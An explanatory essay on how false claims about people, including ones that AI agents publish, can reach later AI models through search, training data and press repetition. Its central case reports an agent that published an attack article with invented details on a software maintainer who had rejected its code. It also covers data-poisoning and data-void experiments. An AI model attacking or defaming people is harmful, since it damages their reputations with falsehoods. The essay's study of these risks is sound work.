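# Can false claims that AI agents publish about real people pass into later AI models?

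## How a claim on a web page can reach an AI model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one in two broad stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a web corpus, a collection of web text that can run to trillions of words. In fine-tuning, developers train the model on smaller, chosen data to shape how it behaves. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini let people exchange messages with a language model, and most can also search the web before they answer. What a stranger writes online can therefore end up in a chatbot's answer, either because the model trained on it or because the model found it in a web search.

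Models now write some of that online text. An agent is an AI model set up to act on its own over many steps, which can include publishing. The model only outputs text, but a program around it treats some of that text as commands, such as opening a page, running a script or submitting a form. The program carries out the commands and returns the results to the model. If the operator has given the agent a login to a blog, the agent can publish an article with one more command, and nobody has to read the article first. In February 2026, an agent published an article about a real person, the software maintainer Scott Shambaugh. Some sites let visitors post comments without a login. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested private copies of WordPress with its default settings. WordPress runs most of the web pages with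 comments in their sample. Three ordinary automation methods could all post comments anonymously. These methods were simple scripts, which an agent can also run.

Odile Brankovar, an invented example, binds books in a small town. Two web pages mention her, one listing her shop's opening hours and the other a parish newsletter with a line about her. A disgruntled customer had left an atlas with her for repair. An AI agent working for him publishes a blog post falsely claiming that she sold the atlas to a dealer in Trieste for 4,300 euros.

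### Retrieval and data voids

Retrieval means fetching web pages or stored documents when someone asks a question and using them to answer it. Suppose another customer asks a chatbot whether Brankovar is trustworthy. The model now usually determines whether to search, as *Look It Up* (2025) describes, and it is likely to search for a name it has little information about. It writes a query, a search engine returns pages from its index, and the model composes an answer from them, usually with links. Retrieval does not change the model itself, so if the post drops out of the index, the next answer will probably not use it.

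Search works badly on subjects that few web pages cover. Golebiewski and boyd, who studied ordinary search engines, called these subjects data voids because so little exists on them that one or two pages determine what a search returns. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, created 56 data voids. They made up harmless claims (for example, that small aircraft at an air show are always red), published one page on each, and 25 days later asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page appeared in 31 percent of 504 answers.

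Where a page was hosted mattered most. Within 48 hours, Google indexed pages that were on an established site or that the researchers had submitted by hand, and these pages appeared in 42 percent of answers. Unsubmitted pages on new sites never appeared. A sceptical tone in the question made little difference. When an answer cited or used the planted page, it included no warning 73 percent of the time.

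The test covered topics rather than people, and newer versions have since replaced the ChatGPT and Gemini models it used. But most private people's names are already data voids. A search for a head of government returns thousands of pages, so one hostile blog post is lost among them. A search for Brankovar returns her opening hours, the newsletter and the post, and only the post bears on whether she is honest. Nobody has written a page contradicting it, because there was no claim to contradict until the post appeared.

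### Training

The route through training is slower, and far more claims are lost along the way. It begins with a crawler, a program that downloads pages and stores copies. Common Crawl, a non-profit whose free snapshots of the web underlie many training datasets, stores each page as the server sends it, without running the page's scripts. Graf and colleagues found that the stored copies therefore leave out automated advertisements, which scripts load afterwards, but generally include readers' comments. They would also include Brankovar's blog post. Software then extracts the main text and discards menus, headers and footers. This may already remove the blog's name, which is part of the post's provenance (the record of who or what produced a text, when, and from which sources).

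Extraction is the first step of data curation, the sorting and cleaning that turns crawled pages into training data. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this process for a recent model. The company began with 245 billion pages, and removing exact copies left 97 billion documents. The English web text among them came to about 101 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Removing near-copies cut this to 47 trillion, rule-based filters cut it to 15 trillion, and a classifier that removed low-quality pages cut it to 6.7 trillion, about one-fifteenth of that English text. Pages that remain can also count for more in training, because Reflection AI repeated its better-rated English pages about one and a half times on average, and the best of them about twice.

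The post about Brankovar might score well with filters of this kind. Graf and colleagues point out that they judge a document as a whole, and nobody designed them to catch a planted sentence. Some developers do score documents for truth. The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), for example, rates each document for factual accuracy, coherence, grammar and several other qualities. That could catch a page that says Paris is in Germany, but it is hard to see how it would catch a false claim about a woman when there is no other information about her to check it against. Reflection AI also filtered out personal data, but such filters usually match text in a fixed format, like phone numbers, and an accusation has no fixed format. Comments go through the same steps, and Graf and colleagues estimate that about 0.13 percent of crawled pages could carry a planted comment through them into a corpus.

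Some developers then have a model rewrite the surviving pages. In tests by Graf and colleagues, about two-thirds of the planted claims meant to change what a model says about a subject kept most of their meaning after rewriting. Models also add errors when they write training text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which used a model as the grader, reports factual errors in 8.65 percent of documents in one sample of such text and 15.09 percent in another, and fewer in real documents.

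Repetition heavily affects what a model retains from pretraining. Kandpal and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), showed that models answer a factual question more accurately when more pretraining documents are about it. For a controlled test in *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues generated biographies from a template, inserted them up to 256 times into corpora of 100 or 500 billion tokens, and trained models from scratch. With sixteen copies in the smaller corpus, a model with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could supply a missing detail almost every time when the prompt contained most of the rest of the biography. Accuracy fell sharply when the prompt contained only the name. Models trained on the larger corpus remembered the biographies less well at the same number of copies. In a smaller model,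 biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end.

Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, 238 times as many as the smaller *Hubble* corpus contains, so it should retain very little of one blog post about Brankovar. But larger models memorise text from fewer copies, and the *Hubble* models are too small to show which effect is stronger in a leading model today.

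Fine-tuning is the last stage of training. Its data will rarely mention a bookbinder, but fine-tuning can change how readily a model repeats what it learned earlier. In the small models that Graf and colleagues trained, ordinary fine-tuning removed most of a planted preference for one company over another.

### People who repeat the claim

People can also spread a claim. Suppose a reporter at the local newspaper searches for Brankovar, finds the post and writes that she "has faced allegations" over a customer's atlas. The sentence is literally true but leaves readers believing something false. An encyclopedia editor then adds a line about it to the article on the town and cites the newspaper. In other cases, the unsourced line appears in the encyclopedia first, the newspaper copies it, and the editor then cites the newspaper. That loop is known as citogenesis. Academic papers can also repeat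 a claim and be cited as its source.

Each retelling also helps the claim reach a model through the other two routes. A newspaper's website is the kind of established host that did best in the experiment by Guerra and colleagues. Deduplication removes copies of the post, but it isn't designed to remove a news story that repeats the claim in different words. A model may also learn more from varied wording than from exact copies. When Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies, the models could still supply the details, and at high repetition the larger model did better with paraphrases when given only the name. A few articles by people who never checked the post could therefore affect a later model more than many copies of the post.

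### Four tests for claim laundering

In claim laundering, a false or slanted claim gains apparent authority through repetition while its origin drops out of sight. Four tests show how far a given claim has gone:

1. Publication: the claim appeared online, and a dated copy shows it.
2. Capture: a search index or a web corpus took it in.
3. Repetition without origin: a model or a publication stated the claim and did not show where it came from.
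4. Survival of correction: the claim kept coming back after someone had corrected or removed the source.

It is easy to show that a claim was published on a web page, but this proves little about whether the claim reached an AI model. It is also easy to show that a search index captured the page, since anyone can run the search. Showing that a corpus captured it is often impossible when the owner keeps the corpus private.

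Guerra and colleagues found their planted pages in 156 answers. Of these, 144 linked to the page beside the claim, seven listed the link without using the content, and five used the content without a link. On a strict reading, only those five pass the repetition test. But even when an answer includes a link, a reader who follows it to the blog may find no sign that an agent wrote the post or that the post had no source.

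A search engine can pick up a correction the next time it visits the page, but a trained model cannot, because its knowledge stops at training. *SourceBench* (2026) gives the example of a website that corrects itself later. Even the next model may learn the old version. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a corpus that draws on Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024, so a page that its owner fixed in 2020 may still be in the corpus in its earlier form. A filter that removes only exact copies will keep both versions because they differ.

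A model may also learn a correction and not use it. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 redrawing of its administrative map. When the prompt contained no date, twelve of sixteen models still gave only the old answer 89 to 100 percent of the time on changes they had demonstrably learned. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found that a model can also retain part of a false claim. They trained a model on Facebook posts that falsely reported more than 180 arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The model often lost the number but still asserted that police had arrested people for arson. In a separate experiment with capital cities, training on the truth restored correct answers to direct questions but did not fix decisions that depended on those answers. One correct answer to a direct question is therefore weak evidence that a correction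 has worked.

### Retrieved, learned or invented

If a chatbot falsely says that Brankovar sold a customer's atlas, it may have retrieved the post just before answering, or it may have learned the claim in training. It may also have made the claim up, in which case any resemblance to the post is a coincidence.

Invention is a plausible explanation, especially for claims about private people. *PhantomBench* (2026) calls it well established that models fabricate more about subjects that are rarer in their training text, and Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, notes that models may fill in wrong attributes for people when there is little context to identify them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical reason. A model cannot work out facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, from other facts. The share of these facts that appear exactly once in training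 is a rough minimum for the rate of invented answers, excluding cases where the model says it does not know. Scarce training text therefore makes Brankovar's blog post hard for a model to learn and also makes the model more likely to invent claims about her.

Switching search off is the simplest way to begin separating the explanations. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) does this with a closed-book test, which keeps the same model and prompt template but leaves out the retrieved text. If the false atlas story disappears over several tries, the model was almost certainly retrieving it. If the story stays, the model either learned it in training or invented it. Even if the story disappears, the model may still have learned it from the post in training, because a bare name is a poor prompt for drawing out what a model has memorised.

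Comparing models with different training cutoffs, the dates at which their training text ends, helps narrow down where a false story came from. If a model from before the post produces the same story with search off, it either made the story up or learned it elsewhere. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) treats the release date as the strict limit on what a model can have learned, except for instructions that the developer updates afterwards. Stated cutoffs are much looser limits. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested models without web access on financial facts from successive months. GPT-6 Astra's official cutoff was the end of April 2026, but its accuracy did not reach its low level until June. A stated cutoff can also be later than the point where a model's knowledge starts to decline. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) found that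 GPT-OSS-120B's knowledge of the news declined after September 2023, although OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024. A gap of a few months between two models' stated cutoffs is therefore weak evidence of where a story came from.

Distinctive wording can help show whether a model's claim came from a particular post when dates cannot. Many models might produce the false claim that a tradesperson had cheated a customer, but hardly any would produce the details of Trieste and 4,300 euros by chance. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely a model is to produce the detail if it took in the post than if it did not. Guerra and colleagues relied on this when they planted made-up names and phrases in their pages, including a non-existent "AeroColor Safety Study 2025", so that they could recognise their own text in an answer without a link.

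A researcher who has a model's training data can search it for the source of a claim. *OLMoTrace* (2025) matches a model's output word for word against everything the model trained on, within seconds. A newer tool in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) finds the longest matching passages and scores each by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the corpus, so the lowest scores mark the rarest wording. Neither tool will find a claim that the model has reworded. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) searches by meaning as well as wording to establish whether a corpus contained the answer to a question. All of these methods need access to the corpus, and most developers keep theirs private.

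## An agent's article about a software maintainer, February 2026

The nearest real counterpart to the bookbinder's case involves matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that volunteers maintain. One of them, the engineer Scott Shambaugh, told the story in four blog posts, all titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Shambaugh (2026) wrote that the library is downloaded about 130 million times a month and described a surge of poor contributions written with AI. The maintainers had responded by requiring a human who understands the code to take responsibility for every contribution.

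Matplotlib's code is on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. Anyone can open a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer can accept or close. Around 10 February 2026, an account named MJ Rathbun opened one. The account's website described it as an AI agent. It ran on OpenClaw, free software about two weeks old that lets a language model carry out tasks on its owner's computer with little supervision. The pull request replaced one function with a faster equivalent in three places. Shambaugh closed it because the maintainers were keeping that task for human newcomers.

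The agent then published an article of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. In a second article the same day, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), it listed what it had done in the two hours since it submitted the code. It had looked up Shambaugh's GitHub profile, searched his past contributions, written the first article, put it on its website with a few typed commands, and posted a link under the closed pull request. It described the result as "a permanent public record".

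### Facts, inventions and motives

Part of the agent's case was factual. Shambaugh had closed the pull request on sight because an AI agent sent it. He had also contributed speed improvements of his own, and the agent counted at least seven. The agent also reported that its change cut a running time by 36 percent, from 20.63 microseconds to 13.18.

The agent made up other details. Shambaugh wrote that the article "presented hallucinated details as truth". One invention is clear from the article itself, which puts in quotation marks a thought in which Shambaugh doubts his worth as a programmer. The agent made this up, since it had no way of knowing what he was thinking.

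The article made its case mostly through inference and omission. The agent attributed a routine decision to insecurity and prejudice without evidence, and did not properly explain why the task was off limits to agents. In his second post, Shambaugh explained that he had found the improvement himself, described the solution and run the benchmarks. This took him longer than making the change would have, but he did it so that a beginner could learn how to contribute. The agent's summary contrasts "his 25% speedup" with "my 36% speedup", although the second was also Shambaugh's idea. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile, and varied too much between machines, to be worthwhile. One reader of the blog fairly objected that a human beginner would then have wasted the effort too.

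A mixture like this is hard to correct. A program could check whether Shambaugh closed the pull request, but no record shows whether insecurity made him do it. A filter that rates documents for factual accuracy would flag little in the article. Shambaugh later took a milder view of the article than his first post suggests. In a March interview for Weiss (2026), *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, he said that he did not consider it libelous. He thought the untrue parts were not materially defamatory, and that some of the damaging parts were technically true but would only be bad if the agent were a person. Turning away a class of people is discrimination, but he did not think the same standard applied to a machine playing a role.

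The article persuaded people anyway. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw across the internet supported the agent. These comments generally appeared where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog, and less often where people had read his post or the full GitHub discussion. His figure is an impression and he was not a neutral observer, but one would expect this pattern when readers see only one account.

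### How much the agent did alone

An OpenClaw agent gets its character from a text file called SOUL.md, which both the operator and the agent can edit. Rathbun's operator came forward anonymously some days later and published the agent's file. Written in plain English, it calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it to have strong opinions, to champion free speech and not to stand down when it is right. It also tells the agent not to be an asshole, and it doesn't mention attacking anyone. In his fourth post, Shambaugh noted that getting a model to behave badly usually takes a jailbreak, a contrived prompt that gets around its safety training, and that this file contains no sign of one.

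The operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator told it to blog often, because reading a blog was easier than answering messages. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking.

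By this account, the operator did not order the article or read it before it was published. When the agent reported the bad reception, the operator told it to "act more professional". One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the surrounding lines suggest that a "not" is missing. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator did not explain why they kept the agent running for six days after the article appeared.

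Some journalists doubted that an autonomous agent was involved. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, written before the operator came forward, said there was no way of knowing whether Rathbun was acting autonomously or was a person pretending to be an AI. Its reporter had contacted Shambaugh and an email address that seemed to belong to the account, but had received no reply from either. 404 Media also pointed to Moltbook, a new social network for AI agents, where people had been posing as agents to make AI look more powerful. Gizmodo's *It’s Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* also said some of the reaction was too credulous.

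A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to extract the account's activity record from GitHub, and Shambaugh reported the result in his third post. The account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and it published the article 8 hours in. A person couldn't have worked like this for 59 hours, so a program must have done most of the work. But the record doesn't rule out that somebody sent the agent an instruction shortly before it published the article. Shambaugh acknowledged in the March interview that someone could have been steering it part of the time.

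He put the odds at 75 percent that the agent wrote and published the article without instruction or approval, 20 percent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 percent that a person wrote it and posed as an agent. The evidence for the first is that the agent researched and wrote two posts of about a thousand words faster than a person could have, in a style with many of the usual marks of AI text. The operator's statement is written differently, with spelling mistakes and with curly apostrophes instead of the straight ones in the agent's posts.

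However, the operator is anonymous, could have made up the personality file, and has published no logs. Somebody also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story taking off, so people could profit from the attention, though Shambaugh thought unconnected opportunists were more likely to be responsible. The odds he gave are his personal judgment. There is much stronger evidence that a model wrote the text than that it did so without being asked.

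Even if nobody asked the agent to write the article, it is unclear who made it so combative. The operator may have written the aggressive lines in the agent's file, or the agent may have added them while revising it. The operator said they did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech were added or changed. They also said the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on.

Shambaugh replies to the doubters that it matters less than they think whether a person ordered the article. If someone did, personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace, and if nobody did, agents can attack people unprompted. He is mostly right about the effect on later AI models, because a crawler stores the same text in either case. The distinction does affect how many such articles there will be, because the number of people with a grudge limits attacks that need an order, and the number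 of unattended agents limits the rest.

### Invented quotations at Ars Technica

On Friday 13 February, the technology news site Ars Technica published Edwards and Orland's article on the incident, *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece*. It quoted the agent's attack but made clear that the words were the agent's, and pointed out that the agent was projecting emotions onto Shambaugh. The attack therefore gained little authority from being in the news.

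The article also attributed to Shambaugh's blog three passages that he had not written. In one, he supposedly warned that inaccurate content about a person can become part of "a persistent public record". Shambaugh noticed the false attributions and said that Ars Technica had not contacted him. Later reports included Aftermath's *Story About AI Being Mean Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*.

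Benj Edwards, one of the two reporters, took responsibility. According to 404 Media, he said he had been ill and rushing to finish, and had accidentally used ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog post in place of direct quotations. He said he and his colleague had written the article's text themselves. Shambaugh had first guessed that ChatGPT failed to open the page, because his blog blocks AI scrapers, and made up plausible quotations.

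The wording favours Edwards's explanation. One of the invented passages calls maintainers "supply chain gatekeepers", and Shambaugh's real post describes an operation against "a supply chain gatekeeper". A tool would be unlikely to produce that phrase by chance, but it could have taken it from another site that quoted him. The programmer Simon Willison, for example, reproduced the sentence on his blog on 12 February (Willison, 2026).

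These quotations are a stronger example of claim laundering than the agent's article. Anyone who opened the agent's blog could find out that an agent ran it, and an unknown blogger's rant has little authority. The quotations appeared on an established news site under the names of two human reporters, with no notice that an AI tool had produced them. They were also bland and close to Shambaugh's actual opinions, so nobody had a reason to suspect them without comparing them with his blog. One of his readers said that Google News carries Ars Technica and that Wikipedia editors can cite it. Of the four tests, the quotations pass the third, repetition without origin. The agent's claims did not pass it at Ars Technica, which named their source.

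The invented quotations are evidence that a chatbot's words can reach the press as the words of a named man. But they contained none of the agent's accusations and did Shambaugh's reputation no obvious harm, so they don't establish whether an agent's attack could spread the same way. In this case, the reporters handled the attack more carefully than the quotations.

Ars Technica took the article down the same Friday. On Sunday it published an *Editor's Note* (2026), in which the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, admitted that an AI tool had generated the quotations and that using them broke the site's written policy. The site apologised to Shambaugh. It later dismissed Edwards, according to Daring Fireball's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Benj Edwards* (2026), which quotes the magazine Futurism.

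Shambaugh regarded this as a check that worked. Ars Technica had a reputation to lose, and readers left more than 1,300 comments on its statement. The false quotations stayed on its site for less than a day, and the people responsible were identifiable and answered for them. With the agent's article, he could complain only to the agent. He said in March that finding the operator would have taken subpoenas to GitHub and then Google. The agent published an apology during the same 59-hour run but left the attack online.

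Still, Ars Technica began checking the article only because Shambaugh, the man it misquoted, happened to read it. The site's first notice explained so little that, according to Shambaugh, some people thought the whole story was false. He asked the site to restore the text and state exactly what was wrong with it. Ars Technica could remove only its own copy. A full copy, including the invented quotations, remains on a personal website with no retraction notice in its text. The only hint of a problem is the page's name, "ars whoopsie", which software that extracts the main text for a web corpus could easily discard. Shambaugh's second post links to an archived copy and reprints one of the invented quotations to disown it. A crawler could therefore collect the same false words several times, with the correction attached to only some of the copies.

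Smaller errors in the coverage have not been corrected, and because they hurt no one, nobody has much reason to fix them. The Decoder quotes the personality file's instructions to the agent as "don't back down" and "speak up", but the wording in the file, which the same page prints in full, is "Don't stand down" and "Call things out". Weiss attributes the rule about human contributors to GitHub, but it was matplotlib's. Edwards and Orland dated the pull request to Monday, but according to the activity record it came after Tuesday evening.

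### What chatbots could find out

In his first post, Shambaugh imagined a future employer asking ChatGPT to review his job application. He wondered whether it would find the agent's article and wrongly report that he was a prejudiced hypocrite. He then asked several chatbots to research the incident, but safety filters often ended the conversation immediately, so he got no answer. He thought this was because the subject was sensitive.

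Two of his readers offered a more specific explanation for why Claude, Anthropic's model, refused. A certain string of characters makes Claude refuse to continue, and people had posted it throughout the agent's GitHub pages. The readers thought Claude had opened those pages to research the story, read the string and stopped. Neither reader reported testing this, and it would not explain refusals by other companies' chatbots. If they were right, strangers had limited what Claude could find out about Shambaugh by posting text that wasn't about him. Whatever the cause, a refusal doesn't show whether the chatbot would have repeated the agent's claims.

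Even a full answer would have been evidence only about retrieval, because the models in use in mid-February 2026 had finished pretraining before the article existed. No published account of the incident includes a test of a model trained later, so nobody has shown that the article or the false quotations entered any model's training.

Such a test would be simple to run on a newer model with search switched off. The invented quotations would be better evidence than the fact that an agent attacked Shambaugh, which the model could have learned from dozens of accurate reports. The quotations' exact wording did not exist before Ars Technica's article, so if a model presented one as Shambaugh's real words, the obvious source would be the article or a copy of it. If the model repeated a quotation but added that Ars Technica had retracted it, it would have learned of the correction too.

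Shambaugh credits his fast reply with protecting him. He had already recognised the author as an AI agent, so he did not fear an unhinged stranger, and he spent hours that same day drafting his own account, hoping to "smother the reputational poisoning with the truth". He wrote that this had worked for now, but that "the next thousand people won't be ready". In the comments he saw, readers who had reached his post or the GitHub discussion sided with the agent less often, which fits his view. His posts and the coverage of them also gave search engines far more than the agent's article to return for his name.

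It is hard to know how much of this to credit to speed. The story was the first of its kind that Shambaugh knew of, and journalists spread his version because the story was new. Someone in the same position a year later could reply just as quickly and get no coverage. Shambaugh also discovered afterwards that the blog's block on AI scrapers applied to his reply, and when he tried to turn it off he could not work out how. A chatbot might therefore be able to open the agent's article but not his reply, in which case it would depend on other sites that had quoted him.

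### Other agent posts and collections of them

Other AI-written text about the people in this story was milder. Another OpenClaw agent, Ember, wrote a comment supporting Shambaugh, which its owner posted under his second post. Ember also wrote that neither the other agent's article nor the invented quotations could be traced to a responsible human. This was false of the quotations, because two reporters had signed the article that contained them. A reader of the fourth post said she had deleted a social media page after a stalker set 300 bots on her, but she gave no details that anyone could check.

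The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. An AI system wrote the summary in the OECD's entry on the dismissal, *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026). The summary names Edwards, agrees with the other reports and ends with the label "AI generated" in brackets. A separate notice warns readers not to report the monitor's contents as the OECD's official view. If someone copied the summary without the label and the notice, an AI system's description of a journalist would look like a statement by the OECD.

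Collections of agents' posts could bring such text into training data in bulk. Shambaugh has already published one for Rathbun, containing the account's GitHub activity, as files that anyone can download. He also asked GitHub to keep the account so that a public record would remain. The agent had published its articles as web pages and saved their source files in a public code repository. Developers train models on both web text and public code, so the attack on Shambaugh could enter a corpus either way.

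None of the accounts traces the article into a dataset made from Moltbook or any other training corpus. A developer using a Moltbook dataset also couldn't assume that AI wrote everything in it. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study which estimated that 54 percent of the activity on the site came from people posing as agents.

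## False biographical claims on Wikipedia that the press repeated

Reporters were printing invented statements about real people long before they had chatbots, and some of those statements came from Wikipedia, which almost anyone can edit. Wikipedia normally keeps every earlier version of an article, with the date of each change and the account or internet address that made it. Anyone can therefore trace these older cases step by step, which is rarely possible with a language model.

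Randall Munroe coined the word citogenesis in 2011 in *Citogenesis*, a strip of his web comic xkcd. It describes a loop in which a publication copies an unsourced statement from Wikipedia and an editor then cites the publication as the statement's source. The original edit may be an honest mistake, and nobody has to lie afterward for the loop to continue. Wikipedia's demand for sources normally leads editors to remove invented statements, but the new citation leads them to keep this one. Munroe added a note to the strip about a popular science book by a respected author, much of whose thesis rested on bad data that traced back to Wikipedia. Academic literature has its own variants, such as a non-existent paper attributed to two real researchers.

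Wikipedia's editors keep a list of known incidents. Of the three best-known false claims about real people on Wikipedia, only one was repeated by the press and then backed up on Wikipedia with a citation to that coverage.

### The minister's extra name

On the evening before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg became Germany's economy minister on 9 February 2009, an anonymous user added a false name, "Wilhelm", to his ten given names on German Wikipedia. The Local's *Wikipedia prankster dupes German media* reports that the tabloid Bild printed the wrong name on its front page the next day, and that Spiegel Online and other major outlets also used it. Spiegel Online had received the correct name from the news agency DPA, but its writer had checked only Wikipedia.

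Wikipedia's editors challenged the false name "Wilhelm" at first. Haase, in a German essay that doesn't name the politician but plainly means Guttenberg, writes that someone on the article's discussion page immediately asked for a source. Many journalists never looked at that page. According to Slashdot's *False Fact On Wikipedia Proves Itself*, an editor removed the name and asked for proof, and someone soon cited a Spiegel Online article in which the minister gave his full name. He may really have recited his names for a reporter, but the "Wilhelm" that the article attributed to him had apparently come from Wikipedia.

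Several accounts describe this last step, but they may all go back to one post on the German media blog BILDblog. *Political tiff, error repeated in press, predictions of doom* (Cryptic C62 and Ross, 2009), published in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, the Signpost, relied on Slashdot, where an anonymous reader had summarised the post. Techdirt's *Wikipedia's Circular Logic Pops Up Again* (2009) describes the same reversal. The Wikipedia article's edit history should show whether the post was right. The copying itself is beyond doubt, because Bild and Spiegel Online both admitted it in corrections.

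### A quotation for the obituaries

When the French composer Maurice Jarre died at the end of March 2009, Shane Fitzgerald, a 22-year-old student at University College Dublin, added an invented quotation about music and death to Jarre's Wikipedia article. He wanted to show that journalists use Wikipedia as a primary source, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Wikiback Effect* (2009). The Irish Times' *Student's Wikipedia hoax quote used worldwide in newspaper obituaries* reports that editors removed the quotation within minutes because it had no source. Fitzgerald kept putting it back until it stayed up for more than 24 hours. The Guardian, the Independent, BBC Music Magazine's website and newspapers in India and Australia all printed it.

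The press copied the quotation from Wikipedia, but no report of the case describes anyone then citing an obituary in Jarre's Wikipedia article to support it. Someone could have done so with a single edit. Editors had removed the quotation because it had no source, and an obituary in the Guardian would have looked like a very good one.

Fitzgerald had invented a quotation that would not distort Jarre's life, and like the invented quotations at Ars Technica, it was bland enough that nobody questioned it. Weeks later, he emailed the newspapers to tell them he had made it up. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, he said that only the Guardian replied in detail and with remorse, and that others treated him as a vandal. The Guardian published a correction, and the BBC magazine and the Daily Mail removed the quotation from their websites, but the Irish Times still found it on dozens of blogs, newspapers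 and other sites.

### Four months on John Seigenthaler's page

The false biography of John Seigenthaler harmed its subject much more, although no newspaper is known to have repeated it as fact. On 26 May 2005, an anonymous user posted a Wikipedia biography of Seigenthaler, a retired journalist who had once worked for Robert Kennedy. It falsely stated that he had briefly been a suspect in the assassinations of both John and Robert Kennedy. It added that nothing had ever been proven, which made the false claim sound careful.

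The Signpost's *Retired journalist complains about false biography* (2005) reports that someone corrected a spelling mistake three days later but left the rest alone. Few other articles linked to the page, and nobody changed it again until 23 September, when another anonymous user replaced the text and called the old version "bogus". By then, websites that republish Wikipedia's articles, including Answers.com and Reference.com, had copied the false biography, and fixing the original did not change their copies. In his USA Today article, *A false Wikipedia 'biography'* (2005), Seigenthaler recalled his mother's warning that gossip, like the feathers from a torn pillow, cannot be gathered back up.

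Of the old examples, these sites are the most like a web crawler, because they copied text in bulk without anyone deciding that the claim about Seigenthaler was worth repeating. But no publication became a source for the claim on Wikipedia, so this was copying too. The newspapers that later covered the story reported the claim as false.

In October, a Wikipedia administrator deleted the old versions from the article's history. This protected Seigenthaler but also hid the best evidence of the text's origin from the public. The user's internet address led to BellSouth, an internet provider, which refused to identify the customer without a subpoena. Seigenthaler chose not to sue. Shambaugh faced the same obstacle twenty years later with GitHub and Google.

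### How long hoaxes survive

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often this happens. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) covers 21,218 hoax articles that editors of English Wikipedia had flagged and deleted. Volunteers check new articles, usually within an hour of their creation. Editors flagged 90 percent of the hoaxes within an hour of that check, 92 percent within a day and 96 percent within a month. About one in a hundred lasted more than a year.

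The first day mattered most to a hoax's survival. A hoax that lasted through it had a 50 percent chance of surviving at least another month and an 18 percent chance of surviving another year. These figures cover only hoaxes that people eventually caught, so they probably understate how long hoaxes lasted. The researchers' own detection program found a Wikipedia article about an invented popcorn entrepreneur that had been there for almost seven years.

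The study compared failed hoaxes with 301 successful ones, which had survived for at least a month and averaged at least five views a day. The successful hoaxes had a median length of 134 words, compared with 105 for the failed ones and 71 for genuine articles. The median successful hoax had 11 links to other Wikipedia articles, almost as many as a genuine article, while the median failed hoax had none.

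Other articles had already mentioned the subjects of 40 percent of the hoaxes that survived, compared with 20 percent of those that failed. In about a quarter of the cases with an earlier mention, it was less than an hour old when the hoax appeared. Anonymous users had added many of these mentions, and the researchers suspect that they were often the hoaxers themselves. An agent that can post on several sites could similarly plant mentions before publishing a false claim.

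Wikipedia hoaxes that lasted at least a week had a median of three views a day. But 24 hoaxes drew more than 10,000 views each, and some were repeated in print. At least one nonfiction book listed Jar'Edo Wens, an invented Aboriginal god, as real before editors exposed the article as a hoax in 2015.

These numbers don't apply directly to Guttenberg, Jarre or Seigenthaler, because Kumar and colleagues counted only whole articles about things that did not exist. Wikipedia has no way to mark one false fact in an otherwise correct article, so they left such facts out, and they name the false claim about Seigenthaler as an example. A false sentence added to an existing biography doesn't go through the patrol for new articles, and it could easily last longer on a page that few people watch.

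The study's final experiment matters more for AI training. The researchers showed people a hoax and a similar-looking genuine article and asked them to pick the hoax without searching the web. People were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A program that also used the creator's past edits and the links and mentions in other articles scored 86 percent on the same pairs. With only surface features such as length and formatting, it scored 47 percent, as expected for pairs chosen to look alike. *HOAXPEDIA* (2024) likewise reports better results from edit histories than from article text. Data curation usually keeps a page's text and discards this other information, so a filter for training data has to rely on weaker evidence.

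### What ended each case

Both 2009 hoaxes came to light because the people responsible admitted them. The anonymous editor of Guttenberg's article confessed on BILDblog two days after the edit, and Fitzgerald wrote to the newspapers. Fitzgerald doubted that anyone would have found out otherwise. Wikipedia's edit history supported his confession, since it showed that the edits came from a computer in Dublin.

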